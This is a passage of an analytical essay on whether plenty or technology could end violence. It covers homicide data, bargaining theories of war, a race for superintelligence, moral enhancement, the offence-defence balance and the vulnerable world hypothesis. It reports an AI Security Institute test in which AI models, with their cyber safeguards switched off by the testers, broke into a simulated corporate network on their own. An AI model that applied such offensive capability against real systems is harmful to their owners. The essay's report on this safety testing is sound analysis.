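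A newer report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* for 2022, gives circumstances for 70.6 percent of homicides. Of these, 22.1 percent resulted from another crime, 34.9 percent followed an argument or conflict, and 15.0 percent were related to violence between partners. A killing can fall into more than one category. Without the killings that resulted from another crime, about 78 percent would remain. If the same share applied to the 20,540 homicides counted in the 2023 report, about 16,000 people would still have died.

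That calculation overstates the share of homicides that scarcity could explain, because many of the other crimes had nothing to do with money. In about half of these cases, the other crime was an assault or a homicide. Robbery, burglary, drug dealing and car theft together account for at most 51.5 percent of the cases, or about 11 percent of all homicides with known circumstances, so removing only those would leave about 89 percent.

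It may also be too strict, since the Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Justice Department, counts disagreements about money or property as arguments. Suppose one argument in four was about money or property. If we removed those killings and every killing linked to another crime, at least 69 percent would remain.

Crime accounts for more of the killing worldwide. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates in *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021* (2023) that organized crime and gangs cause around 22 percent of homicides worldwide and 50 percent in the Americas. UNODC's *Global Study on Homicide* (2023) links nearly 40 percent of all homicides to crime of some kind.

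| Killings removed | Share removed | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2006: linked to another felony (FBI, known cases) | 25% | 75% |
| United States, 2022: another crime led to the killing (*Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, known cases) | 22% | 78% |
| World: organized crime and gangs (UNODC) | 22% | 78% |
| World: all crime-related killings (UNODC) | nearly 40% | just over 60% |

There were about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021. Removing 40 percent would leave about 275,000, more than the 244,600 deaths from organized violence in 2025. The world figures are less certain than the American ones because some countries record more than 85 percent of their homicides with unknown causes.

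Plenty might not even remove all the gang killings. Gangs make much of their money from drugs, which are expensive because they are illegal, and cheaper production would not make them legal. How much gangs kill also seems to depend heavily on whether they are competing for control. Ecuador's homicides rose by 407 percent between 2016 and 2022 as trafficking gangs fought each other. But UNODC reports less violent crime in the parts of São Paulo that a single gang dominates, and Japan has prominent organized crime groups but only 0.23 homicides per 100,000 people. Gangs in these places presumably still want money, but they have fewer rivals to fight for it.

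### How rich and rational parties can still go to war

Governments usually plan wars, whereas many killings in arguments are impulsive, so plenty might seem more likely to prevent wars. If both sides are rich and know that war is destructive, they have good reason to make a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) showed that a deal better than war nearly always exists, and then asked what could stop rational leaders from reaching it.

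Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute something worth 100. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, the winner takes all of it, and each side loses 10 by fighting.

1. War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A, on average.
2. War is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B.
3. A therefore prefers any share above 50 to war. B prefers any share above 30, which means it will let A have anything below 70.
4. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both.

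In general, if A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B, as fractions of the prize, both sides would accept any split that gives A between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so such a range exists whenever war costs anything. This assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the sides can divide the prize.

Plenty can widen this range, because the range depends on the cost of war relative to the value of the prize. If oil becomes so cheap that the disputed territory is worth 50 instead of 100, and war still costs each side 10, both sides would prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 80 percent to war. But AI might also reduce the cost of war. If robots replace soldiers and the cost to each side falls from 10 to 2, the range for the original prize shrinks to between 58 and 62 percent. Nobody knows which effect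 would be larger.

Some prizes are hard to divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, since leaders can pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) likewise argued that a bargain is still possible when the prize is indivisible. Plenty could make compensation harder, though, because a government that already has all the money and goods it wants has little reason to give up a holy site for more of them.

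#### Hidden information

One obstacle is that A may not know how badly B wants to avoid war. Suppose war would cost B 10 if it is determined and 30 if it is reluctant, and A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is reluctant. B will fight rather than give up more than 70 if it is determined, or more than 90 if it is reluctant.

If A demands 70, it gets 70 for certain. If it demands 90, it has a 60 percent chance of getting 90 and a 40 percent chance of a war worth 50, for an average of 74. If A is rational, it demands 90 and accepts a 40 percent risk of war.

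B cannot remove the risk by announcing that it is determined, because a reluctant B would make the same announcement. Fearon proved that in a model of this kind, announcements with no downside for the country making them leave the risk of war unchanged. A warning is more believable if it comes with a step that a reluctant country would be less likely to take, such as mobilizing its army, but that step can itself bring war closer. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

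Governments may also disagree about who would win. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about its own strength, and explaining its plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

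More wealth would not solve this problem, but better information might. For example, both governments could let a trusted AI inspect their forces and give each side only the information it needed. They would first have to agree on an AI that neither could manipulate.

#### A shift in power

War can also happen when neither side has any secrets. Suppose A and B share an income of 100 a year for ten years, and a war now would decide who gets all of it. A has a 60 percent chance of winning, and war costs each side 100. War is worth 500 to A and 300 to B. If they split the income 60 to 40 every year, A gets 600 and B gets 400, so each is 100 better off.

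Now suppose A is about to develop a new weapon that will raise its chance of winning to 95 percent next year. From then on, fighting would bring B an average of 45 (5 percent of the remaining 900), less than the 100 it would cost, so A could take everything and B would have to accept it. Even if A offered B all of the first year's income to keep the peace, B would end up with only 100, so it does better by attacking now, which would leave it with 300.

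A would promise to stick to the 60–40 split, but B has no reason to believe that A would keep the promise once it had the weapon. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. In his account, the declining country fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival to attack. German leaders in 1914 had this kind of fear about Russia's growing army, though Fearon thinks it made them more willing to risk war and did not cause the war by itself. Powell found that several different commitment problems all involve large, rapid shifts in power.

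A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. In the earlier example, with a single prize of 100 and costs of 10 each, A might win 75 percent of the time if it attacks first but only 45 percent if B does. A would then gain from a surprise attack unless a deal gave it at least 65. B, which wins 55 percent of the time if it attacks first, would need at least 45. Those shares add up to 110, so no split can satisfy both. Fearon doubted that the advantage is often this large, but a smaller one still leaves less room for a deal.

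These examples require only that each side wants more for itself and can't rely on what the other says or promises, so they could all happen without hatred, poverty or stupidity.

### A race for superintelligence

Superintelligence could cause an unusually large and fast shift in power, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that the first state to build it might be able to overpower all the others, so rivals would not wait for that state to finish.

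"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of advanced AI, by cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that the threat of sabotage could deter states from trying. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that governments make clear how they would escalate and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

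In the ten-year example, sabotage would give B an alternative to war. If B could easily delay A's new weapon every time A got close to finishing it, A's chance of winning would stay near 60 percent and the 60–40 split could last. Sabotage is a sensible answer to the commitment problem, but it only works if B can see how close A is to finishing the weapon.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that B might not be able to. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argued that spies and satellites can watch chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, which could bring a rival much closer to superintelligence without any new buildings. A government could therefore act too late, or bomb a project that was no threat. In the plan's defence, the largest projects today are hard to hide because they have thousands of staff and use as much electricity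 as a city. Projects would become easier to hide if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed.

Knowing that plenty is coming also seems unlikely to stop rulers from fighting in this example. Suppose the shared income were 1,000 a year instead of 100, and war still cost each side 100. B could expect 3,900 from attacking now but at most 1,350 from waiting, even if A gave it all of the first year's income. The gain from attacking rises from 200 to 2,550 because control of future income is worth more when that income is larger.

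People care less about extra wealth the more they have, so a country might be content with a tenth of an enormous fortune and see no reason to risk war for the rest. But a weaker country would still need some guarantee that it would receive its share.

### Changing the motives themselves

If plenty leaves most motives for violence in place, perhaps technology could change them. Greater intelligence might not be enough, because whether a mind is peaceful depends on what it wants as well as on how well it reasons. Some enthusiasts for the Singularity think motives would change by themselves, because intelligent beings can see that violence is stupid. Cooperation does especially benefit animals that can recognize each other, remember who cheated and gossip about it. But intelligence also helps people who want to do harm, just as a calculator will solve an equation correctly whether the answer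 helps to land a spacecraft or aim a bomb. Stalin, who had millions of people killed, worked hard and had an excellent eye for detail.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu propose changing people's motives. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality evolved in small groups, where people cared about relatives and neighbours and could do only limited damage. Modern technology lets a few people kill millions, and it is generally easier to do great harm than great good. Making people cleverer would speed up the invention of weapons. So they recommend ordinary moral education alongside research into moral enhancement, the use of drugs or genetic changes to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In a 2008 paper, they argued that if a safe method existed, there would be strong reasons to make it compulsory.

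No method yet exists for changing minds to remove the motives for violence, and early experiments show how hard it would be to design one. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin. The volunteers became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several others, and less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game. The drug may have made them gentler, but people who put up with unfairness are easier to exploit. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2011) found that oxytocin, a hormone often linked with trust, made Dutch men favour other Dutch people over outsiders. Later researchers have failed to replicate several oxytocin findings, so this one is uncertain. If it is right, a drug that increases kindness within a group could worsen conflict between groups.

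In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce makes the more radical proposal of using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. People would still feel better or worse at times, but even their worst moments would be pleasant. He would also redesign predatory animals or phase them out. Abolishing suffering might weaken the desire for revenge, and perhaps reduce some violence that comes from misery. It would not obviously weaken ambition, since a cheerful person can still want to rule others, and it would not solve the commitment problem. Pearce also wants to make people more empathetic, which would probably do more to prevent violence than making them happier.

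John Harris, another British philosopher, objects to moral enhancement because he thinks it threatens freedom. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), he quotes the God of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that there is no virtue in doing what you cannot help doing. If a drug made murder unthinkable, people who took it would deserve no credit for not murdering. He also argues that the emotions behind wrongdoing are necessary for a moral life, since the anger that leads someone to attack a stranger can also lead someone to defend one. He would rather improve people's reasoning and education.

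Persson and Savulescu reply that an enhanced person would act for the same reasons as people who are already good. Most people could not bring themselves to torture a child, and nobody thinks them less free for it. This is a strong answer to Harris if the treatment only makes people more sympathetic or fair-minded, since they would still weigh reasons and choose, but a weaker one if it makes a particular act impossible.

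For that harder case, Savulescu and Persson imagined a God Machine in a 2012 paper. The machine monitors everyone's thoughts but changes a person's mind only when they decide to commit a terrible crime such as murder. Savulescu and Persson accept that this would take away the freedom to commit such crimes, but they argue that freedom is only one value among several and that preventing murder could be worth the loss. Murder also destroys all of the victim's freedom. Harris's objection shows that the machine would take away something valuable, but it doesn't show that this loss outweighs the value of the lives saved.

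Even if the replies to Harris succeed, the people most likely to commit violence may be the least likely to accept voluntary moral enhancement. Halving their number would reduce ordinary murder, but Bostrom has estimated that it would do little against weapons that let any one of them destroy a civilization. Countries would face a similar problem, because one whose citizens could no longer fight could not defend itself against a neighbour that had only pretended to treat its own.

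If enhancement is compulsory, someone has to force it on those who refuse, which is violence by the definition used here. The officials who choose and enforce the treatment would start out unenhanced. They could exempt themselves, or define a moral person as one who obeys them.

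## Testing whether defence would beat attack

Even if nobody changes what violent people want, technology might still make their attacks fail, as Tesla hoped his particle beam would. Whether it could do so depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of protecting against it. If a dollar of protection could defeat a million dollars' worth of weapons, few attacks would succeed, even if many people still wanted to attack.

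### Shields, fog and backup copies

*Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, introduced many readers to nanotechnology, the idea of building machines atom by atom. Drexler worried about machines that could copy themselves outdoors. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, he warned that artificial plants might outgrow real ones, "crowding the biosphere with an inedible foliage". He proposed an active shield of tiny defensive machines, spread through the environment, that would recognize and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria.

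Such a shield would have to respond quickly, because a replicator that doubles every hour grows from one machine to about a thousand in ten hours, a million in twenty and a trillion in forty. Defenders may win easily if they arrive after ten hours, but they have probably lost if they arrive after forty.

A shield built for this purpose would not stop a knife attack. It might also miss a weapon its designers never imagined, or attack the wrong things. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, objected in 2000 that the shield could attack the living world it was supposed to protect, like an autoimmune disease, and that nobody could rule this out.

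Getting the shield into place may be even harder. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann expect engineers to be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before anyone can build it. Countries could use that time to design a shield openly and then all switch it on together. But a country that was ready early might attack instead, which would give its rivals a reason to strike first, much as in Fearon's commitment problem. They offer "no simple answer". The problem may never arise, since Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, found no consensus that this kind of manufacturing is feasible.

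Utility fog would protect people more directly. In *Utility fog* (1993), J. Storrs Hall imagined robots about as wide as a human hair, called foglets, that could imitate most everyday materials by gripping and releasing one another. Gizmodo quotes his suggestion that people fill a house with foglets, "running air in background mode", under the control of an operating system. Hall first thought of the fog as a replacement for car seat belts, because it could hold every part of a passenger's body in a crash. In principle, it could also stiffen around a fist or slow a bullet.

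A 10-gram rifle bullet travelling at 900 metres a second carries about 4,000 joules of energy. To stop it within one metre, the fog would have to push back with an average force of about 4,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 400 kilograms, on an area smaller than a fingertip. The same force could easily kill a person. Nanotechnology Now lists squeezing and hitting real objects at a distance among the powers the fog would give its user. The fog might therefore end fist fights, but whoever controlled its operating system could still use it to attack anyone in the house. The fog also would not stop a poison the victim had already swallowed.

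Unlike bodies, uploads could be defended by keeping backup copies. If an upload saves a copy every midnight and an attacker deletes the running version at noon, the upload can restart from the copy with half a day of memories missing. Philosophers disagree about whether the restarted mind would be the same person.

But the copies create a new danger. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) that uploads would be extremely vulnerable by default. Anyone with access to the computer could erase, alter or copy them without their noticing, so their personal safety would depend on computer security.

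Keeping more copies makes death less likely and theft more likely. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed and a 1 percent chance of being stolen each year, adding a second copy cuts the yearly chance that every copy is destroyed from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, but raises the chance that at least one is stolen from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

| Copies kept | Chance of losing every copy in a year | Chance that someone steals at least one |
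|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 3.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion billion | 9.6% |

The figures for losing every copy understate the risk if all the copies run on the same software, since one flaw could then destroy them all.

Stealing an uploaded mind could be worse than murder. A thief who ran 1,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed could put them through a combined million years of experience in one calendar year, and could restart any copy that broke down or died. The original might never find out, and restoring the original from a backup would not help the stolen copies. Encryption would protect a copy in storage, but ordinary computers have to decrypt a mind to run it. Methods for computing on encrypted data might one day let an upload run on a machine whose owner could not read it, but they are still far too slow for anything as large as a brain.

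### The case that destruction spreads faster

Joy's objection to shields was part of a wider argument in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large, visible factories. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to be different, because small groups could misuse them with little more than knowledge, and some of the products could copy themselves. He thought humanity should give up the most dangerous lines of research. He relied mostly on a forecast based on how fast computers were improving.

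Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum argued in *The Future of Violence* (2015) that technology increasingly lets anyone attack anyone else from anywhere, so each person has far more potential attackers to fear. One of their examples is Luis Mijangos, a Californian who broke into computers used by about 230 people and blackmailed women and girls with intimate pictures. He used a wheelchair and did not need to go near his victims. The case shows that one person can reach hundreds of victims, though he killed none of them.

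The political scientist Daniel Deudney uses the word "omniviolence" for a world in which small groups, or even individuals, can kill on a scale that once required a state. He argues that destructive power tends to leak from governments to smaller groups as knowledge spreads and costs fall. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis starts from a similar worry.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen asks whether anyone will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen expects someone to find one eventually, because physics has already produced surprises of this kind. Shortly before the first atomic bomb exploded, Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, was sure that it would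 never go off. Nielsen admits he relies partly on intuition, and he adds that whether a recipe is ruinous depends on which defences people develop first.

Sceptics such as Pinker and the political scientist John Mueller reply that very few people want to kill indiscriminately, and that those who try usually find it harder than they expected. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, a fortune and several years to prepare, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, far fewer than it wanted to kill.

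This reply is persuasive about the past, but it depends on attacks staying difficult. Suppose one person in 10 million would try to cause a catastrophe in a given year. In a population of 8.2 billion, that is 820 people. If each has one chance in 100,000 of succeeding, the world should expect one catastrophe about every 120 years. If technology makes success 100 times as likely, it should expect about four every five years, even though no one has become more violent. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicts a similar change in computer crime, with AI very likely increasing attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but probably not changing what they want.

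Some historical evidence supports the optimists. According to *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that attackers and defenders have both become far more capable in computing and biology over the last century, but the balance between them hasn't shifted much. He also points out that deaths in war show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* responds that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance, because an attack that is certain to succeed may kill few people if the victims surrender at once.

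*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* supports this answer with a formal model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is much stronger, because small armies are enough to deter attacks. When attack is much stronger, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. The states do worst in between, because they need large armies to keep the peace and fight large wars when deterrence fails. In this model, a technology that helps defenders a little could leave both states worse off.

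Defensive weapons can also provoke attacks. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* gives the example of systems that shoot down missiles. A country with a reliable missile shield could attack others without fearing retaliation, so a rival might decide to strike before the shield was finished.

### What happens as both sides invest more

AI may help both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that the effect of both becoming more capable at once can depend on how much they already invest. A country that walls off half its border gains little, because an invader can go round. If both sides double their spending, the defender can wall off the rest, and the invader may be worse off despite having twice as many soldiers. France left much of its Belgian border outside the Maginot Line, partly because of the cost,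 and Germany took advantage of this when it invaded in 1940.

Their model of software works in a similar way. A program contains *N* flaws. The attacker looks for flaws to exploit and the defender looks for flaws to repair, and each finds them at random. If the attacker makes enough effort to find *A* flaws and the defender enough to find *D*, with neither number larger than *N*, the attacker can expect to hold this many flaws that the defender has missed:

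*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

If the attacker and defender each find two of 10 flaws, the attacker can expect to have 2 × 8 ÷ 10 = 1.6 usable flaws. The last column below gives the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw, assuming each side finds exactly the number shown.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
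| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When attackers and defenders both invest more in finding software flaws, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of them, and the defender benefits after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It gives some reason to hope that very capable AI will eventually make software safe.

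The last column shows that when both sides find nine of the ten flaws, the attacker still has a usable one nine times out of ten. If one flaw is enough to do serious harm, finding most of them barely helps the defender, who has to find them all. Real defenders also face new flaws whenever programmers change the software. But if attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender.

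Defenders gain the later advantage only if they can eventually cover every route an attacker might take. They probably can't do this against missiles. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. Each missile then has a 4 percent chance of getting through (0.2 × 0.2), so on average two out of 50 reach the ship. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 reach it. The ship could reverse this trend only by surrounding itself with a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think a wall of defensive drones is more plausible, because drones can hover and coordinate, but they are far from sure.

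Violence in general would be much harder to cover than software. A program has a finite number of flaws at any one time, but nobody has a list of all the ways to injure a person, and new inventions keep adding more.

### Attack and repair in 2026

The latest evidence on computer security shows attackers gaining rapidly under test conditions. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers had followed a security review and had not deliberately left a way in. They had expected the network to resist AI models for much longer. The figures below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

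| OpenAI model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) notes that a model had first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

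Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three ways the test conditions favoured the attacker. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. So the results do not show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company. They also come from a single network. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular found that the earlier of the two successful models could do real damage to many systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

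AI is also helping defenders. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand security fixes in October. Richard Horne, who leads the NCSC, said AI was making it possible to find and fix flaws faster than ever. How much safer the fixes have made Linux depends on how many serious flaws it had, which nobody knows. Defenders may be close to finding them all if there were 1,200, but they have barely begun if there were 100,000.

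For a while, repairs increased without a comparable rise in attacks, but that seems to have changed. On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved was new, and many victims had apparently neglected basic precautions that were already available.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI currently favours attackers because defenders can't use it as freely. This is plausible, since a criminal loses little when an automated attack fails, whereas a hospital could lose a great deal if an automated defence shut down the wrong machine.

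Small drones give attackers a cheap way to cause physical harm. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine attributed 577 civilian deaths and 3,288 injuries in 2025 to short-range drones, up from 226 deaths and 1,528 injuries in 2024. These drones caused about 23 percent of the 2,514 civilian deaths the monitors verified in 2025. The true numbers are higher, because the monitors count only cases they can confirm. The figures for soldiers are less reliable, but Ukrainian officials estimated in early 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides.

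Defences against these drones often work. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. But if a drone costs $500 and 70 percent fail, each hit costs only about $1,700, so a defence can stop most attacks and still lose to a weapon this cheap. The war is weaker evidence for omniviolence, because two governments supply the drones, train the pilots and pay for the factories.

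### Rebuilding on secure foundations

Peterson and colleagues argue that any physical protection run by computers will be only as safe as those computers, so they would start by rebuilding ordinary computing. Engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, which gives each program only the powers it needs. A photo viewer, for example, could open the photograph the user chose but could not read the user's email, so an attacker who took over the viewer would gain little.

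Their best example is seL4, a small operating-system core that has a mathematical proof of its security and also withstood a determined attack by professional testers. A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including those nobody has thought of, as a claim of impossibility requires. But this proof assumes that the hardware behaves exactly as its designers describe, and it cannot stop a user from giving the password to a thief.

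Cost is the main obstacle to adopting secure systems, since companies have invested trillions of dollars in less secure software. A small firm can often avoid attack despite poor security because criminals prefer larger targets, and by the time it has grown, replacing everything is too expensive. Peterson and colleagues suggest gradually building secure systems alongside the old ones until they can replace them, much as cities strengthen buildings against earthquakes when owners renovate. They doubt that a disaster would speed this up, because frightened organizations tend to spend more on the methods they already know.

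They also want many different parties to control the protection. In their version of the active shield, the defensive machines would watch one another and act at once against any that malfunctioned. This would make it harder for one company or government to turn the shield against everyone else, but it would not help if most of the machines shared the same flaw or most of their owners agreed to misuse them. The paper acknowledges that even a decentralized shield would hold an effective monopoly of force.

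### When the protection fails

Defences can cause harm without any attacker. On 17 November 2026 the US National Security Agency lost the use of an internal network that carries classified messages. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed urgent repairs to PHP, a programming language used by many websites. According to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), AI had helped to find the flaws, and some systems did not "come back up" as expected after the repairs.

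The same report describes failures that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose network fault stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. These failures cannot all be blamed on security repairs. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix, but did not say what the fix was for. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of an attack or of a link between the outages. Goldstein (2026) writes in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that the absence of an attacker was what made the outages frightening.

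Owners who install a repair quickly risk breaking their own systems, but waiting risks an attack, and criminals can use the published repair to find the flaw it fixes. Owners face this choice more often as AI finds more flaws.

Security software itself can do even more damage. In July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security program, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The program could cause so much disruption because customers had given it deep access to their machines to protect them.

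In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow explained why such accidents happen. Some systems have so many interacting parts that nobody can foresee every combination of faults. Some are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure causes the next before anyone can understand the problem and step in. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with both properties. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

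Critics of Perrow point to organizations that run dangerous, complicated systems with very few accidents. Airlines are a good example, since flying has become far safer even as aircraft have become more complex. But the industry learned from many separate crashes, each of which left nearly all other aircraft intact. People could not learn this way from the failure of a single shield that protected everyone.

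Suppose 1,000 towns each have their own shield, and each shield has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. About ten towns would lose their protection each year, and the other 990 could help them. If all the towns shared one shield with the same chance of failure, the average would still be ten a year, but in most years every town would be safe, and about once a century all 1,000 would lose their protection at once. Separate shields prevent this only if their designs differ, and a thousand designs would cost far more to build, test and repair than one.

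## Testing whether watching everyone would stop attacks in time

Governments could watch every possible attacker and step in while someone is still preparing an attack, instead of protecting every target. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He describes a system that would watch everyone on Earth all the time, but he does not conclude that anyone should build it.

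### The hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial inventions, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent would be about 1.2 billion of today's 8.3 billion people. The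 two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share of humanity.

The semi-anarchic default condition is the state of the world today. It has three features:

- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
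- People and governments have many different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

He then sorts the ways a technology could devastate such a world into four types.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who would cause the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A small number of people who want destruction |
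| 2a | "Safe first strike": a country can destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival responds | Powerful states that fear an attack |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight harm for ordinary reasons |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | Scientists who intend no harm |

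The strangelets example is extremely unlikely, but experts do make mistakes of this kind. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 would produce an explosion of 6 megatons. It produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that they made this mistake and not one in their earlier calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

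Watching individuals would mainly help if nuclear weapons became easy to make. It would not prevent an accident in a physics experiment, and a government that watches its citizens perfectly can still attack another country. Bostrom thinks stronger control at home might even make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. So he also requires global governance strong enough to restrain states.

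Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Past safety can't settle the question. Nielsen (2023) illustrates this in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* with an imaginary planet where the air is carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out, and the sand is magnesium with a thin unreactive coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. Then a chemist learns to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, and sets the sand on fire. Burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the fire spreads across the planet. Nielsen did not work out the chemistry in detail, but if he is right, millions of years without a fire would have given the inhabitants no warning.

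### Why he doubts that restraint or better motives would be enough

People could try to avoid drawing a black ball. Bostrom thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. He favours avoiding particularly dangerous research, such as work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers, and speeding up protective work, such as monitoring disease outbreaks. This delays the danger but doesn't remove it if destruction stays easier than protection. Secrecy also fails eventually, because other scientists make the same discovery. Governments could hardly control access to a material as common as glass the way they control access to plutonium.

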